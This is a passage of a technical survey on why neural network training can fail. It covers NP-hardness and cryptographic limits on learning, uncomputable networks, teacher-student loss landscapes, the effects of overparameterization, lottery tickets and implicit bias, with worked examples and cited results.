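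Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer by hand, fixed part of the second, and trained only the matrices that control where the second layer's two heads attend. They also started two of the matrices with slightly smaller values off the diagonal. If all the entries start out equal, the weights sit on a kink of the ReLU, and under the usual convention that the slope there is zero, the backtracking head never switches on. It is still unknown whether gradient descent would find the same solution when training both layers from a random start.

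## Is the obstacle gradient descent, or would any algorithm fail?

The obstacle is gradient descent for some problems, while for others any efficient algorithm would fail. Some proofs of failure cover a single training procedure, as Shoshani and Shamir's parity theorem does. Others, such as the statistical query bound, cover a family of procedures but not methods like Gaussian elimination. The strongest results cover every efficient algorithm, so a better optimiser won't help with those problems.

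An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. At size $n=100$, $n^3$ steps is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. The class NP contains those where an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-complete problem has an efficient algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

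### Training a network with three units

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network whose $n$ inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two hidden units, which feed one output unit. All three are threshold units, which output one value if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a cutoff and another value otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network classify every example in a labelled set correctly, even when the number of examples is only proportional to $n$.

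Each hidden unit divides the input space with a plane, and the output unit receives only which side of each plane a point is on. A network can therefore fit the data if two planes isolate all the positive points in one of the regions they form.

The proof translates set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete, into training data. In set splitting, someone lists some subsets of a set, and the task is to divide the set into two parts so that no listed subset falls entirely in one part. Blum and Rivest use one input for each element and label these points:

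- The point with all zeros is positive.
- For each element, the point with a single 1 in that element's position is negative.
- For each listed subset, the point with 1s in its members' positions is positive.

Suppose the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the listed subsets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Putting 1 and 3 in one part and 2 in the other solves the problem. The matching network has one hidden unit that is on when $-x_1+3x_2-x_3>-\tfrac12$ and another that is on when $3x_1-x_2+3x_3>-\tfrac12$, and its output is positive only when both are on. The points 100 and 001 switch off the first unit, and 010 switches off the second. The three positive points, 000, 110 and 011, leave both units on.

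The translation also works in reverse. If one hidden unit accepted 000 but rejected both 100 and 010, it would also have to reject 110, because the change in its weighted sum from 000 to 110 is the total of the changes from 000 to 100 and from 000 to 010. But 110 is positive, so the two units must reject different members of every listed subset, which gives a valid split.

The network could instead fit the data by confining the negative points. In the example, the parallel planes $x_1+x_2+x_3=\tfrac12$ and $x_1+x_2+x_3=\tfrac32$ do this whatever the listed subsets are. Blum and Rivest rule this out by adding three inputs and six more labelled points. With these additions, any efficient algorithm for deciding whether the network can fit its data would solve set splitting efficiently.

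Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, stress that this is a worst-case theorem. If P and NP differ, every efficient training algorithm fails on some datasets, but the datasets people care about may not be among them. The theorem is also about fitting every example, though Blum and Rivest mention an earlier result by Judd that the problem can remain NP-complete when a network only has to get two-thirds of its examples right. However, Judd's networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs.

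A different network may also make the same data easy to fit. Blum and Rivest considered a version whose output is positive when exactly one of the two hidden units is on. Training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But exactly one unit is on when the two units' weighted sums, minus their cutoffs, have opposite signs and therefore a negative product. That product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold unit that receives the inputs and all those products, about 5,000 values for 100 inputs, can therefore compute the same function. Finding its weights means solving a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming does in polynomial time.

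For networks with real-valued weights, the general problem may be harder still. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al., 2021) proves that deciding whether any weights bring a given network's total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Researchers widely expect that problem to lie outside NP. If it does, then for some networks and datasets good weights exist, but there is no short proof of this that can be checked quickly.

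### Three terms or three-part clauses

*Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) gives a case where a larger class makes the problem easy. Under its demanding definition of learning, a learner receives random examples from an unknown source. Whatever the source, it must return a rule with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, in time polynomial in the size of the target rule and $1/\varepsilon$. Proper learning requires the returned rule to have the same form as the target, while improper learning allows another form.

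The target here is a three-term DNF formula. It consists of three terms joined by "or", and each term joins some inputs or their negations by "and". For example,

$$f=x_2x_3\;\lor\;x_1x_3x_4\;\lor\;x_1x_2x_4$$

is true when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, or $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are, or $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are. Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm properly learns such formulas unless NP = RP, which would mean that efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Few experts expect this.

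One version of the proof uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Deciding whether three colours are enough to give joined points different colours is NP-complete. For example, a graph might have four points, with lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Each point becomes a positive example with a 0 in its own position and 1s elsewhere, so point 1 becomes 0111. Each line becomes a negative example with 0s in the positions of the two points it joins and 1s elsewhere, so line 1–2 becomes 0011.

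Suppose points 1 and 4 are red, point 2 is green and point 3 is blue. Each colour gives a term containing the variables of all points *not* of that colour. The terms are $x_2x_3$ for red, $x_1x_3x_4$ for green and $x_1x_2x_4$ for blue, and together they make the formula $f$ above, which accepts all four positive examples and rejects all four negative ones. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples gives a colouring, in which each point is coloured by the first term that doesn't contain its variable. (Terms with negations can be rewritten without them here.) If two joined points shared a colour, that term would contain neither of their variables and would accept their line's negative example.

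Suppose the examples in each group are equally likely and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the probability of any one of them. The learner must then classify every example correctly. Whenever a colouring exists, it has to return a formula that reveals one, so it would solve graph colouring.

The way out is to let the learner return a 3-CNF formula, in which clauses of at most three parts, each joined by "or", are all joined by "and". Every three-term DNF has an equivalent 3-CNF:

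$$T_1\lor T_2\lor T_3=\bigwedge_{a\in T_1,\;b\in T_2,\;c\in T_3}(a\lor b\lor c).$$

If one term is true, every clause contains a true part from it. If all three terms are false, each has a false part, and the clause made of those three parts is false. For the example this gives $2\times3\times3=18$ clauses, which simplify to

$$f=(x_1\lor x_2)(x_1\lor x_3)(x_2\lor x_3)(x_2\lor x_4)(x_3\lor x_4).$$

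A 3-CNF is easy to learn by elimination. The algorithm starts with every possible clause of up to three literals, about 1.3 million for 100 inputs, and deletes each clause that some positive example violates. It never deletes a clause of the true formula, so the learned formula never accepts a negative example. Given enough positive examples, the learned formula also accepts nearly all new positive examples.

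On the colouring data, with four or more points, elimination leaves a formula that means "at most one input is 0". It fits perfectly because each positive example has one 0 and each negative example has two. The learner returns the same formula for every graph with the same number of points, including graphs that can't be coloured with three colours. So the larger class lets it predict correctly without solving the colouring problem. The difficulty came entirely from having to write the predictor with three terms.

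Letting the learner return a 3-CNF instead of a three-term DNF enlarges the class and makes an unattainable model attainable. Pitt and Valiant note that allowing rules from a larger class never makes this kind of learning harder, since the learner can ignore the added rules. Kaiming He's plain networks don't contradict this, because adding layers changed how gradient descent behaved, whereas in Pitt and Valiant's setting the designer may choose a new algorithm to suit the larger class.

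Only some ways of enlarging the class make learning easier. Pitt and Valiant proved that ten-term DNFs remain hard to learn even if the learner may use 17 terms, again unless NP = RP. The choice of class also matters for rules such as "an elephant has at least five of these twelve features". These are hard to learn if every feature must have a weight of 0 or 1, but related work found an efficient method for learning classifiers with arbitrary real weights.

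The larger class can also require more data. A standard bound on the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. For 100 inputs, the base-2 logarithm is at most 476 for three-term DNFs and about 1.3 million for 3-CNFs. A learner that uses 3-CNFs accepts a higher estimation error to remove the optimisation error.

Users sometimes want a simple model, for example because they need to understand its decisions. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) notes that finding the best sparse, accurate model is generally NP-hard for several kinds of simple model, including decision trees and rule lists. To judge whether the search is worthwhile, it proposes checking whether several different learning methods perform about equally well on the data. If they do, there are probably many good models, and one of them may be simple.

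### Hidden keys

Even when proper learning is hard, a larger class may help. Cryptography can rule this out. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. We can turn this into a learning problem where each input is an encrypted message and its label is one bit of the original message. A small program containing the secret key computes every label correctly, so a good model exists. Anyone can also produce unlimited, correctly labeled training data by encrypting random messages. But a learner that used these data to predict the labels of new inputs would be recovering part of each message without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can do this, whatever class its model comes from.

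Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, applied this idea to much simpler targets. They showed that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) or threshold networks with a fixed number of layers could be used to break RSA encryption. So if RSA is secure, some functions that small networks can compute are hard to learn, even when the learner may return a much larger network.

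These results rest on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP means only that some instances of a problem are hard, but encryption needs the typical instance to be hard. Among hardness results, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, focuses mainly on these because they capture a strong sense in which computation limits learning. They are still conditional. Pitt and Valiant point out that if P = NP, most reasonable classes are learnable, since an efficient algorithm could search for a rule that fits the examples.

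### Networks that no algorithm can compute

In all the cases so far, an algorithm with enough time could succeed, for example by trying every possibility. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) describes problems for which even unlimited time isn't enough. The paper is about reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, as when an MRI scanner records fewer numbers than the image has pixels. A common method is to look for an image that matches the measurements and has a sparse description, meaning one with few non-zero numbers.

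They proved that accurate networks for this task always exist. They also proved that for any whole number $K$ above 2 there are classes of well-behaved problems in which all of the following hold:

- No algorithm can reliably compute a network accurate to $K$ digits. Randomised algorithms can't do so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
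- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits from a small, fixed number of training examples.

An algorithm can read a real-number input to any chosen precision, but not exactly. This can make every algorithm fail, as in the toy problem of minimising $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to $a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are close to 1. If $a_1$ is larger, the solution is $(1/a_1,0)$. If $a_2$ is larger, it is $(0,1/a_2)$. If they are equal, both are solutions, and so is any weighted average of the two.

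Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both exactly 1. The algorithm can read only finitely many digits before it answers. It would have read the same digits if either $a_1$ or $a_2$ had been larger by a small enough amount. The solutions to those two problems are close to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and one answer can't be close to both. Randomizing doesn't avoid this, because the algorithm can't be right more than half the time on both problems. Yet for each problem, some network outputs the correct solution.

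Colbrook and colleagues also trained networks on three classes of such problems. The errors stayed at about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, even with more precise inputs. The theorem matters in practice only when the unattainable digit matters. For a class with $K=10$, eight correct digits are attainable from few examples. They also showed that success is possible if, roughly, two different sparse images never produce nearly the same measurements. Under that condition, which is typical of MRI, an algorithm can compute networks that are accurate and stable, meaning that a small disturbance in the measurements causes only a small change in the image.

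Other researchers have found similar barriers in ordinary training. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) describes networks that provably come close to minimising a standard loss but that no randomised algorithm can compute with probability above one half. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss of a particular shallow network. This result concerns only exact minimisation, so it doesn't imply that training does badly on typical data.

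### Can a learner acquire human-like behaviour?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, used complexity theory to argue that learning from data can't produce human-like AI in practice. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data, pairing situations with things people do in them, and who may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The engineer only needs a reasonable chance of finding a program, below some size limit, that picks a human behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. As in weak approximation, this margin can shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer.

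The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An algorithm receives samples, each a string of bits with a one-bit label, and is promised that either some small, efficient program always predicts the label or no small program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that telling these cases apart is intractable, but an efficient learner of human behaviour would make it tractable. We could run the learner several times on the samples and test each resulting program on fresh ones. If any program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect one exists, and if none does, there is almost certainly no perfect one.

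Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" rather than anything like human minds, and that human-level AI is not inevitable. They add that current systems fail to meet even the paper's low standard, and that impressive performance on ordinary tests hides this.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The argument gives the learner samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance source, which needn't have anything to do with people. A learner that works on human behaviour may fail on such samples, and then no contradiction follows. The proof needs a learner that succeeds on every source that a computer can sample efficiently. Learning theorists already knew that no efficient algorithm could do this much harder task under standard assumptions.

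Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, and a learner suited to its patterns can exploit them. Chess players' moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy notes that the same proof would apply to photographs labelled by content, or even to images labelled as darker or lighter than mid-grey. Both tasks are learnable. The mistake is like calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because logic puzzles in general are NP-complete, even though many special cases are easy.

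Van Rooij and colleagues describe their theorem as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because the engineer's perfect data make the task easier than it is in reality. Guerzhoy replies that the requirement to handle every data source makes the task harder, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of learning from human data.

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour itself contains something unlearnable. A person can encrypt a message with pen and paper, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. But the task may become easy if the data include the written intermediate steps. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, a person can't do the task either, so failing at it wouldn't make an AI less human-like.

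In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could efficiently produce beings with human language, their appearance on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. This argument is weaker than the objection about data because evolution didn't learn from records of human behaviour, so its success doesn't show that training on such records will work.

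The theorem holds for learners that must cope with any source, but its extension to human behaviour fails. The claim that present systems miss the low standard is also hard to believe. Chance performance here means choosing a behaviour at random from all possible ones, and a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is far more likely than a random string of symbols to be something a person might say. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the failures appear in more complex situations. But the theorem describes growth without limit and gives no size at which failures begin, so only tests of actual systems can show whether they fail there. Guerzhoy agrees with them on the narrower point that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

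## What stops gradient descent, and why do extra parameters often help?

Gradient descent stops where all the slopes are zero, and it slows to a crawl where they are tiny. Hardness proofs establish that training must fail on some targets, but they don't describe what happens to the weights when it does. To find that out, researchers study the loss surface, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. Training can stall on this surface in several ways:

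- At a bad local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, although a better model exists further away.
- In a flat region, the slopes are zero or nearly zero in every direction, so gradient descent has nothing to follow.
- At a saddle point, such as the all-zero start of the three-weight model, some direction leads down, but the descent may be so gentle at first that leaving takes a very long time.

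Extra parameters often help because they give gradient descent a way down from some bad local minima, and perhaps also because they make a random initialization more likely to contain something useful. They help much less when the gradient contains almost no information about the target, as with parities of many bits.

### Students that fail to copy their teachers

To study these obstacles, researchers need a task for which a perfect model certainly exists, so they use a network with fixed weights, the teacher, to label the inputs. A second network of the same design, the student, trains on those labels. The student would have zero loss if it had the teacher's weights.

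Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a very simple teacher, which adds up $k$ ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}[v_i\cdot x]_+.$$

The weight vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal and have length 1. The student is a sum of $n$ such units. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent uses the exact population loss, so the student effectively has unlimited data. Researchers had analysed this problem in several earlier papers, hoping to show that it has no bad local minima. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20 units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a bad local minimum.

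| Teacher's units | Student the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 18 | 90.0 | 36.9 | 0 |

At 20 units, 94% of same-size students got stuck. With one extra unit, far fewer did, and with two or more, none did.

Gradient descent only gets close to a point with zero slope, so the runs alone don't prove that these minima exist. Safran and Shamir therefore used a computer to verify, without rounding errors, that at each stopping point the slopes were almost zero, the surface curved upwards in every direction, and the curvature couldn't change quickly nearby. Together, these facts mean that the loss is higher everywhere on a tiny sphere around the point than at its centre, so there must be a true local minimum inside the sphere. The loss at the stopping point was also too far above zero for that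 minimum to be a perfect model.

In the six-unit case, five of the student's units each nearly copy a different teacher unit and also lean slightly towards the sixth. The student's remaining unit points roughly away from that sixth teacher unit instead of copying it. The student is still fairly accurate, with a loss (half the mean squared error) of about 0.025, compared with 1.02 for the best constant prediction.

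### Easy and hard teachers of the same size

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, asked whether some teachers are harder to copy than others of the same size. Their networks have one hidden layer, and each unit has input weights, an output weight and a bias, which shifts the point where the unit switches on. They compared three kinds of teacher:

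- In "maximally dissimilar" teachers, the units point in directions as different as possible, and half of them have an output weight of $+1$ and half $-1$.
- "Standard" teachers have random directions and output weights and no biases, as in most earlier studies.
- In "minimally dissimilar" teachers, all the units point within 22.5 degrees of a common direction and have an output weight of $+1$.

The students were the same size as their teachers and were trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. Sandbrink and colleagues followed gradient flow, then switched to a second-order optimiser, which also uses the curvature of the loss, to bring each student to the bottom of the valley it had reached. They counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below $10^{-18}$. The table gives the success rates of ReLU students, each based on 1,500 runs.

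| Hidden units | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar (%) | Standard (%) | Minimally dissimilar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 64.8 | 48.3 | 31.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 50.5 | 27.1 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 63.4 |

A student that matches its teacher perfectly exists in every setting tested. The gap was even wider with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. With eight units and two inputs, 509 of 1,500 students matched maximally dissimilar teachers, and none matched minimally dissimilar ones.

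Students failed in two ways. Some had a unit whose bend had drifted outside the range of the data. Such a unit may be off for every example, so its slopes are all zero and it never moves again, or on for every example, so it contributes only a straight line. Other students kept all their bends within the data but settled on a wrong arrangement, such as two units copying the same teacher unit. Minimally dissimilar teachers produced more drifting units, and maximally dissimilar teachers produced more wrong arrangements.

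Sandbrink and colleagues traced the drifting units to a poor initial match between student and teacher. In experiments with a single unit, a student whose output weight began with the wrong sign never succeeded. Random students have units pointing in many directions, so each teacher unit is more likely to have a student unit near it when the teacher's units also point in many directions. Letting the output weights learn faster and the biases more slowly raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher. Changing these learning rates doesn't change the loss surface, so the surface alone doesn't determine whether training succeeds.

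### Hard to learn without bad minima

Some models in a class can be unattainable even when the loss surface has no bad local minima. This is true of the tree tensor networks that Furman and colleagues studied, under some conditions.

A tree tensor network combines its inputs two at a time. Each input bit enters as a pair of numbers, $(1,0)$ for a 0 and $(0,1)$ for a 1. A node takes two pairs, $(a_0,a_1)$ and $(b_0,b_1)$, and outputs a new pair, in which each number is a weighted sum of the four products $a_0b_0$, $a_0b_1$, $a_1b_0$ and $a_1b_1$. The eight weights at each node are trainable. To compute a parity, every node outputs

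$$(a_0b_0+a_1b_1,\;\; a_0b_1+a_1b_0),$$

which is $(1,0)$ if the two bits are equal and $(0,1)$ if they differ. For 32 inputs this takes 31 nodes and 248 weights.

Furman and colleagues proved that, for any target the network can express, every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum with zero loss. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm setting only passes through other minimum-norm settings, so the condition isn't very restrictive. Even without this condition, every setting with nonzero loss is connected to one with lower loss by a path along which the loss never rises. They verified the local-minimum theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

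The class still contains every parity, so Kearns's statistical query bound applies to it. Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points cause the difficulty. Their example is the setting where every weight is 1/2. The network then outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for every input, which amounts to giving even odds. With $n$ inputs, they proved that near this point $\theta_0$

$$L(\theta)\;\ge\;L(\theta_0)-C\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^{\,n/2+1}$$

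for some constant $C$. They call this a saddle of order at least $n/2$. At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls with the square of the distance, so moving 0.1 away lowers it by something like 0.01. With 32 inputs the exponent is 17, and the same move lowers the loss by at most $C\times10^{-17}$.

A flatter saddle can take far longer to escape. Starting ten times closer to the saddle added about nine steps in the three-weight model, but it multiplies the escape time by about $10^{15}$ on a surface that falls with the 17th power of distance from the saddle.

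The proposition describes one saddle and doesn't prove that training passes near it. The theorem about local minima depends on the squared loss, the tree shape and a target that the network can express, and Furman and colleagues show that relaxing these conditions can allow bad minima. But the theorem still refutes the idea that a model is attainable whenever the surface has no bad minima. The theorem guarantees only that a downhill path exists, and gradient descent may take exponentially long to make progress along such a path because it follows the local slope.

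### What one or two extra units do

The smaller students could already copy the teacher exactly, so the one or two extra units in the larger students added no expressive power they needed. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explained how the extra units help. If a student is stuck at a bad local minimum, splitting one of its units, with weights $w$, into two units with weights $w/2$ leaves the function and the loss unchanged. They proved that this point is a saddle in the larger network, under a condition on the sizes of the units that held in their experiments.

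We can see where the way down comes from by pushing the two halves apart, to $w/2+\delta$ and $w/2-\delta$. Their combined output changes by

$$\max\big(|\delta\cdot x|-\tfrac12|w\cdot x|,\;0\big).$$

This is a small ridge along the boundary where the original unit switches on, and zero elsewhere. If the student's predictions are too low on average along that boundary, the ridge lowers the loss. A single unit can't produce such a ridge.

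The larger network can also have bad minima away from the split point. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out exactly when several symmetrical families of bad minima exist, for teachers with as many units as inputs. One family disappears when the student has one extra unit. Another exists for six or more inputs when the student is the same size as the teacher, and for eight or more when the student has one extra unit. It disappears with two extra units. This agrees with Safran and Shamir's runs, where the smallest student to get stuck had six units when it was the same size as the teacher, and nine when it had one extra unit. Arjevani and Field's analysis covers only these families, so it doesn't rule out other bad minima.

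Extra units also make the loss surface worse near the perfect solutions. When student and teacher are the same size, the surface around each perfect solution is convex, like a bowl. Safran and colleagues proved that with even one extra unit, it is no longer convex, however close we look. The perfect solutions then form a continuous set, because two student units can add up to one teacher unit in any proportion. Students with extra units still succeed more often.

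### Networks larger than the dataset

Fitting the training data can be almost trivial for a much larger network. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) argued in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* that this happens when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. If the weights below that layer are random, its outputs on different examples will generally be linearly independent, so some choice of output weights fits the data exactly without changing the lower weights. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 units, finding those output weights means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns. Livni and colleagues stressed that networks this large will overfit in any reasonable scenario.

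They also saw a benefit from extra units at more modest sizes. They labelled random 150-dimensional inputs with a teacher network of 60 ReLU units, then trained student networks with one, two, four and eight times as many units. SGD converged much faster in the larger students.

Later proofs cover gradient descent on all layers of very wide networks. A common argument is that each weight in such a network has to move only slightly to fit the data. Over such short distances the output changes almost linearly with the weights, so the loss surface is nearly bowl-shaped. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which combines fixed features and doesn't learn new ones.

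These proofs require very wide networks. For $n$ training examples, Kawaguchi and Huang list earlier guarantees that need on the order of $n^2$ or $n^6$ weights for one hidden layer, and in one case more than $n^{60}$ for deep networks. With 50,000 examples, even $n^2$ is 2.5 billion. Their own guarantee needs far fewer weights, but it assumes smooth units, inputs scaled to length 1 and Gaussian starting weights. They also proved that no network with fewer weights than $n$ times the number of outputs can meet their standard, which requires fitting every possible set of labels. Structured targets can need far fewer weights. Safran and Shamir's student networks had at most 400, and the successful ones fitted unlimited data.

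Arguments about very wide networks can't explain why one or two extra units help. Safran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the kernel approach can't explain the learning of even a single ReLU unit unless the network's width is exponential in the input dimension.

These guarantees also don't conflict with the hardness of parity, because they concern training loss. Abbe and Sandon's network, for example, fitted its 1,000 training images of a 13-by-13 grid but did no better than chance on new ones. Fitting alone would give a low population loss only if the training set covered most of the possible inputs, and that grid has $2^{169}$ of them.

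### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed another reason why larger networks train more easily. They trained a network from random starting weights and removed the weights that ended up smallest. They then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained this smaller network. They repeated the cycle, removing about a fifth of the remaining weights each time.

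Frankle and Carbin trained a network with 266,000 weights to classify handwritten digits. A smaller version, which kept 21% of the weights at their original starting values, reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. They called this smaller network a winning ticket. When they kept its connections but drew new random starting weights, it took 2.51 times as long as the winning ticket, and its accuracy was half a percentage point lower. The class was the same, so the starting weights made the difference. Both small networks eventually reached 100% training accuracy, so the original starting weights improved speed and accuracy on new images.

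They conjectured from this, but did not test, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialised part of a large network. A larger network contains more candidate parts. Doubling a layer from 20 units to 40, for example, raises the number of different groups of ten units from about 185,000 to about 848 million.

The method needs a full training run of the large network to identify the ticket, so it shows that a small network with good starting weights exists but doesn't provide a way to find it with less computation. It also works less well on harder tasks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) compared small networks trained from their original starting weights and from new ones. The table gives their accuracy.

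| Network | Full network (%) | Small, original start (%) | Small, new start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, low learning rate | 88.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, standard learning rate | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

In the last two rows, the original starting weights were little or no better than new ones. Frankle and colleagues found that small networks could still match the full ones if they started from the weights the full network had reached early in training. They linked this to the randomness of SGD, because small networks matched the full ones only when two copies of the same small network, trained on the same data in different random orders, ended in the same connected low-error region. For larger networks this was true only after some initial training, so a good start depends partly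 on training itself.

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the comparison on other networks, including ones that learn a probability distribution for each weight. In two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, accuracy stayed about the same with new starting weights or with connections shuffled within each layer. This suggests that the share of weights kept in each layer matters most in these networks. The original starting weights and connections mattered most in a small vision transformer.

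### Where the help ends

Doubling the width doesn't always let a student network match its teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students twice as wide rarely matched "hard teachers". How a network is enlarged also matters, since adding layers to He's plain image networks made training worse.

With long parities, wider networks have more slopes, but each is still almost independent of the target. Livni and colleagues also showed that, under a complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that two-layer networks with a slowly growing number of threshold units can compute, even if the algorithm may return a much larger network.

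Extra parameters also allow many different models to fit the training data equally well. Livni and colleagues expected extremely large networks to overfit, but Kawaguchi and Huang trained a network with far more weights than training images, and it still did well on new natural images.

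## When many models fit the training data, does training choose the better one?

Training often chooses the better model, but ordinary training can also return a worse one that fits the data equally well, and sometimes a worse model has a lower loss than the correct one. In these cases training successfully lowers the loss, but several models tie or nearly tie for the minimum and differ on new inputs. In Bottou and Bousquet's error decomposition, $f_n$ is no longer a single function when models tie, and the estimation error depends on which of them training returns.

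When several models fit the training data equally well, a training procedure tends to return certain ones, and this tendency is called its implicit bias. Suppose the model is $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the only training example has inputs $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ and target 5. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=5$ have zero loss, including $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is always twice the slope with respect to $w_1$, so gradient descent starting from zero moves $w_2$ twice as fast and stops at $(1,2)$. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect fits.

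Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. This cancels the factor of two, so both weights move equally and end at 5/3. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest maximum weight. For the new input $(1,0)$, the two trained models predict 1 and 1.67.

Neural networks have implicit biases too. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies SGD with added noise and weight decay on networks with one hidden layer. It proves that, in the limit of infinite width and vanishing noise, the units line up along finitely many directions, so the network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. The training inputs limit the number of directions, regardless of the network's width.

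### Convolutional and fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, each unit has its own weight for every value in the layer below. In a convolutional network, each unit covers only a small patch, and units at different positions share the same weights. This suits images, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as a convolutional one if its weights outside each patch are zero and the rest are repeated at every position.

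Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that ordinary training can nevertheless need far more examples in the larger class. In their task, the input is $2d$ random Gaussian numbers, and the label records whether the first $d$ or the last $d$ have the larger sum of squares. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose someone rotates every input, in training and testing alike, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones. The first layer of a fully connected network uses only weighted sums $w\cdot x$, which don't change if $w$ rotates with $x$. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and each gradient step rotates along with the data. The trained network's predictions therefore have the same distribution as before.
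2. A procedure that learns the original task from $n$ examples must then also learn every rotated version from $n$ examples.
3. Gaussian inputs look the same after any rotation, so only the labels can reveal which version the learner faces. Each label supplies at most one bit.
4. The number of versions that disagree with one another on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs is at least about $(C/\varepsilon)^{d(d-1)/2}$, for some constant $C$. Picking out the right one takes on the order of $d^2$ bits, and so on the order of $d^2$ examples.

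The number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs doesn't grow with $d$, because the network adds up the squares within each half by design and only has to learn how to compare the totals. The lower bound holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width, trained with or without momentum and weight decay, and with any schedule of step sizes.

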